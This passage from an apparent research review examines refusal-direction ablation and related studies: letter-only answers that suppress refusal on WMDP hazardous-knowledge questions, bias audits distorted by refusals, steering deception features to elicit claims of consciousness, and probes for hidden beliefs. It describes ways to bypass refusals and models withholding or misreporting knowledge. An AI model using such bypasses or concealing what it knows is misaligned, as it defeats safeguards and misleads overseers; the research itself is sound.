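| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented or off topic | 5 | 4 | 2 |

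The intact models already answered nearly half of the questions accurately, and the edit added two accurate replies. This is little evidence that the edit released much hidden knowledge.

Qwen3-8B was the model that invented answers, for example by describing Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. Frank puts its confabulation rate at 72 per cent and describes these replies as naming wrong events or wrong dates. In the detailed ratings, those two categories total 59 per cent, and the figure comes near 72 only if generic filler is included. Another 19 per cent of replies were garbled and 1 per cent were accurate. The ratings pool several edit strengths, including some that pushed activations far past zero, so some of the confabulation may be ordinary damage to the model.

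With its safety direction removed, the same model described no wrong events. Frank takes this as evidence that only the political direction is entangled with historical knowledge. But the model gave no fully accurate answers, and it still refused 35 per cent of the time and evaded 23 per cent, so it had fewer chances to invent anything.

Refusal ablation may have little to remove in newer models. On Chinese-language questions, refusal in the Qwen family went from 6 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B to 25 per cent in Qwen3-8B, then to zero in two Qwen3.5 models. Meanwhile, an automated judge's score for adherence to official narratives, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 4.33 to 4.83 to 5.00. The scores come from a single judge model, and Frank found that judges of this kind identify political framing too readily, but the rise is still a good reason not to measure censorship by counting refusals. Frank's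 edits show that refusal on some topics depends on the directions he removed. The evidence that the models contain knowledge that they leave out of their answers comes mainly from the comparison between languages.

### Knowledge questions and the one-letter answer

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model that declines a technical question could have answered it. They used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and made an open-ended version by removing the options. They asked Llama-3.1-8B each open question ten times and Qwen3-8B eight times.

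Llama refused some open questions in most of its ten attempts, but almost never refused them in multiple-choice form. In that form, it got them right about as often as the questions it never refused, so the refusals don't indicate that it lacked the knowledge.

The instruction to answer with a single letter, rather than the options themselves, is what stops the refusals. Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended but answered correctly as multiple choice, and added parts of the usual prompt one at a time. They measured the probability that the reply opens with "I", which began 99.5 per cent of the model's refusals and only 1.7 per cent of its other replies. With the question and options alone, this probability was about 0.5. Adding a sentence saying that the task was multiple choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding an instruction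 to answer with a single letter cut it to about 0.05, in all three wordings they tried and wherever they put it in the prompt.

The activations show a similar difference. At layer 11 of Llama, activations for frequently refused questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction when the questions were open-ended, and less than 0.04 when they were multiple-choice, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The difference was much weaker in Qwen.

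Epifantsev and colleagues tested whether choosing a letter actively suppresses refusal or whether the instruction just makes refusal irrelevant. They disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that contribute most to the scores of the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal opening rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling randomly chosen heads from the same layers changed neither probability by much.

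They call this direct evidence that selecting an answer competes with refusal, but it is weaker than that. The probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to 1, so anything that makes the letters less likely must make other tokens more likely, including "I". The random heads don't control for this, because disabling them left the letters as likely as before. A better test would compare the gain for "I" with the gains for other tokens that aren't letters. The rise to 0.05 is also small compared with the 0.5 the model reached without the letter instruction, and refusal did not return in Qwen or when the letter instruction was in the system prompt.

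Another ablation in the same study removed the refusal direction, which lowered refusal on the open questions but barely changed the letter probabilities in the multiple-choice version. Refusal therefore wasn't lowering the multiple-choice score, so the score can be read as a measure of what the model can retrieve or recognise. Recognition is easier than recall, though, and Epifantsev and colleagues cite earlier work in which models exploited the answer options without seeing the question. The score is very weak evidence of whether the model would refuse the open version of a question, which is a problem for anyone who cites it as a measure of safety.

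### Bias audits that discard refusals

Researchers who audit a model for bias often delete refusals before scoring the rest of the replies. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) studied what this removes. They gave three small models prompts about American and North Korean people with various mental health conditions. The prompts in one dataset asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person, and those in the other asked what action someone should take.

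Only Llama 3.1 refused, and it did so unevenly:

| Llama 3.1, 60 replies per group | American | North Korean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, questions about feelings | 20 | 43 | 2.15 |
| Refused, questions about actions | 33 | 58 | 1.76 |
| Left to score, questions about feelings | 40 | 17 | |
| Left to score, questions about actions | 27 | 2 | |

On the questions about actions, an audit that discards refusals would compare Llama's 27 replies about Americans with two about North Koreans, and those two can't represent the 58 that are missing.

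Including the refusals in the analysis doesn't solve the problem, because a polite refusal contains little that looks biased. When Kashif and colleagues left refusals out, a language model rated replies about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as replies about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.03. One word list showed a larger disparity with refusals included, but only because it contained "can" and the software had split "can't" in two.

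Unlike refusal, hedging seemed more common in replies about Americans. Among the replies that weren't refusals, 28 of 160 about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. But much of this difference comes from refusal. Llama wrote 25 of the 36 disclaimers and used them at similar rates for both groups when it answered (18 of 40 replies about Americans and 7 of 17 about North Koreans), but it refused more often about North Koreans. Removing refusal would therefore probably shrink the difference. The two models that never refused still hedged unevenly, with disclaimers in 10 of 120 replies about Americans and 1 of 120 about North Koreans.

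With refusal ablated, Llama would answer all 60 prompts in each group, and researchers could compare the content of the answers without gaps left by refusals. They would still need to count the original model's refusals, because refusing one group more often is itself unequal treatment. The ablation also would not explain why Llama refuses more often for North Koreans. Kashif and colleagues note that the cause might be caution about sanctions rather than bias about nationality.

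They didn't run an ablation, but they describe *Silenced Biases*, a 2026 study by Himelstein and colleagues that steered models past refusal to score the answers that refusal had hidden. The edit could cause some of the bias in such answers, just as editing caused the optimism of Fafuła's models. Asking harmless questions about both groups being compared would help show whether the edit shifts answers about one more than the other.

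### A psychology experiment with missing answers

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) reports an experiment on favouritism that has the same problem. Psychologists have found that people give more to members of their own group even when the groups are based on something trivial, such as a preference for one painter over another. Bose gave this allocation task to GPT-OSS-120B. The prompt either named the psychological study or presented the task as routine, and it used either the textbook groups or invented ones decided by a coin flip. Some prompts also added a one-sentence personality.

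The model often declined to divide the points at all. The refusal rates, from 160 trials per cell, were:

| Groups | Study named? | No personality | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | No | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Textbook | Yes | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Invented | No | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Invented | Yes | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

The model refused much less often when given either personality. Naming the study made refusals more common for the textbook groups but less common for the invented ones. Bose measured favouritism as the points given to the model's own group minus those given to the other, divided by the total. For the textbook groups, when the study was named, favouritism was between 0.215 and 0.248 with no personality or the agreeable one. These averages leave out refusals, and refusal rates differed between conditions, so the averages come from differently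 filtered sets of trials.

A simple bound shows how much this matters. If a share $q$ of trials ended in refusal and the remaining trials had average favouritism $\bar f$, then the average over all trials lies between

$$(1-q)\,\bar f - q \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-q)\,\bar f + q,$$

because favouritism on any trial is between $-1$ and 1. With $q = 0.238$ and $\bar f = 0.23$, the true average could be anywhere from about $-0.06$ to 0.41. With the agreeable personality's refusal rate of 2.5 per cent, the range is only 0.20 to 0.25. The extremes are unlikely, but without a personality the data can't even establish that the model would favour its own group on average.

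Ablating the refusal direction could narrow that range by getting the model to answer in every trial. Bose calls this the natural complement to this experiment but didn't attempt it. The ablation may be difficult in GPT-OSS-120B, whose refusal direction gave poor control over behaviour in the experiment described earlier.

Both of these studies nearly missed their main finding because their search for refusal phrases didn't recognise "can't" when it was written with a curly apostrophe. In Kashif and colleagues' data on actions, this error would have reduced the ratio from 1.76 to 1.15. In Bose's data, it made refusals look like formatting failures. Anyone who uses a phrase count to check whether an ablation worked could make the same mistake and conclude that the edit had removed refusals that were still there.

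### Claims of experience

Most chat models deny having subjective experiences when asked. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, found that a prompt can lead them to report such experiences instead. The prompt, which didn't mention consciousness, told the model to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked the model what direct subjective experience, if any, there was in the current state of the interaction.

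Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported an experience in 66 to 100 per cent of replies after this prompt. Six of them did so in 0 to 2 per cent of replies after a history-writing task, after a prompt to generate ideas about consciousness, or with no preceding task. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, reported an experience in every trial without a preceding task but in only 22 per cent of trials after the prompt about consciousness. Berg and colleagues suggest that mentioning consciousness triggers a trained disclaimer, which the other prompts avoid.

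A simpler explanation may be that the prompt, like the single-letter instruction, suppresses the disclaimer by restricting how models answer, without changing anything else. The prompt also included instructions to follow the directions precisely and not to drift into "abstract, third-person explanations or instructions to the user". A statement such as "as an AI language model, I do not have experiences" is close to the kind of explanation this rules out. The history and consciousness prompts had no such ban. Adding it to the control prompts would test this explanation.

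Berg and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B whether it was conscious while suppressing or amplifying sparse autoencoder features whose labels concern deception or roleplay. If the model's claims to be conscious were an act, suppressing these features should make the claims rarer. Instead, the model claimed to be conscious in 96 per cent of 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16 per cent with them amplified. Berg and colleagues infer that the denials may be the roleplay.

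The edits added a fixed amount to each feature, so they didn't hold deception constant across prompts. This headline comparison is also between suppression and amplification, not between suppression and the unsteered model. Some replies under amplification, such as "I am a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness," suggest another explanation. Amplifying features related to deception may have filled the answer with ideas of illusion and pretence, which lead naturally to "I am not conscious".

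### Do the features merely loosen a trained denial?

Developers train commercial models to disclaim consciousness, so suppressing the features might weaken the effect of that training and show nothing about honesty. Berg and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this.

If suppressing the features loosened a general habit of denial, the model should have made some claims of experience after the control prompts too. It made none in 20 trials per prompt, with the features suppressed or amplified. This is some evidence against a general loosening, but zero in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent, and the denials may have been too strong for the loosening to show. The rise from 16 to 96 per cent is about 4.8 in log-odds, and the same rise would take a rate of 0.13 per cent only to 14 per cent. A uniform loosening would therefore fit the data if claims after the control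 prompts were very rare to begin with.

They also applied the steering to requests for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, which training discourages. A judge rated how objectionable the replies were from 1 to 5. With the features suppressed, the averages were between 1.00 and 1.35, so suppression didn't remove the model's restraint in general. But it could have weakened that restraint partially and still left every reply at the bottom of the scale. Amplifying the features made a larger difference, raising the average score to 2.05 for toxic content and 1.90 for political content.

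Even a perfect result on harmful content wouldn't settle the question, because a model can have separate tendencies to refuse harmful requests and to deny a human-like inner life. Joad and colleagues found different directions for the two. The steering could weaken the denials without affecting the refusals.

The remaining argument comes from TruthfulQA, where the model answered 44 per cent of questions truthfully with the features suppressed and 20 per cent with them amplified. This supports a link between the features and truthfulness, but it doesn't show that suppression made the model more truthful than normal, since amplification alone could account for the difference. More truthful answers about common misconceptions also wouldn't show that a claim of consciousness is true. Berg and colleagues don't claim that the models are conscious, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out partial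 unlearning of trained behaviour.

They didn't ablate a refusal direction, which would be the more direct test. Like tests of injected thoughts, that test would need many control trials and some questions with a known answer of "no", such as whether the model has a body.

### Looking for a hidden belief

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that deny sentience internally represent the denial as false. They trained classifiers on the models' activations to predict the true answer to a yes-or-no question, regardless of what the model was about to say. The training data included questions with known answers, and for some of these the model was instructed to always say "yes" or always say "no".

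In their most useful check, on trained denials, they asked models whether they had certain kinds of restricted knowledge, which the models probably have but tend to deny having. On new questions, Qwen3-32B answered "no" while the best classifier gave "yes" a probability close to 1. On 51 questions about sentience, the classifier mostly agreed with the model's "no", although a classifier that can detect trained denials of knowledge might be expected to detect a false denial of sentience too.

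Kaiser and Enderby then tried a self-referential prompt similar to Berg and colleagues'. The table gives average probabilities of "yes" before and after adding it:

| Model | "Yes" about itself | Classifier, about itself | "Yes" about humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.05 | 0.96 → 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.22 → 0.45 | 0.20 → 0.22 | 0.96 → 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 → 0.16 | 0.15 → 0.27 | 0.87 → 0.85 |

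The models became more likely to answer "yes" to questions about themselves, which partly replicates the effect of the prompt. Most of the rise came from a few questions, such as whether the model can attend to its own mental states. In Qwen and Llama, "yes" answers about humans also became much less likely, which a trained denial of machine consciousness would not explain. At least part of the prompt's effect on these two models seems to have been to make them less confident in their answers in general.

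This rerun repeated the prompt but not the feature steering, so it did not test the 96 and 16 per cent figures. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that steering may change what the model believes about itself instead of stopping it from lying, and they propose applying their classifiers to steered models. If the classifier's answer changed along with the model's, the steering would have done more than let the model report what it had been withholding.

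The absence of a hidden "yes" is only moderate evidence. Two other classifiers missed the trained denials about knowledge, so the result depends heavily on one method. Training could also have changed the model's internal answer along with its reply, which would make the denial sincere but still a product of training. Ablating refusal would probably change little in such a model, because there would be no contrary answer to uncover.

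### Self-reports from models without refusal

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested the effect of removing refusal before asking models about their own replies. The experiment starts a model's reply with text the model didn't write, then asks the model whether it intended the reply. The *recognition gap* is how much more often the model claims to have intended a control reply than a reply with inserted text. When refusal was removed, this gap disappeared instead of growing.

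Ablating the refusal direction brought this gap to within 6 points of zero in all six models. The reduction ranged from 14.3 points in Gemma-3-12B to 73.9 in Qwen3-14B. Ablating random directions also reduced the gap in the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, though by less. The contrast was clearest in Gemma-3-27B, where ablating a random direction left an average gap of 17.6 points and ablating the refusal direction left a gap of 2.4.

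The intact model may identify the inserted text as something it would have refused to write, which is a simpler explanation than refusal carrying a form of self-knowledge. Removing refusal removes that clue. Ablation also produces a model that might well have written the text itself, so it changes the correct answer along with the report, and reporting the text as intended is no longer clearly a mistake.

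Inserting text that is harmless but out of character, such as a factual error the model never makes by itself, would avoid this difficulty. Neither the original nor the edited model would have written that text, so if the edited model still denied writing it, its recognition would not depend on refusal.
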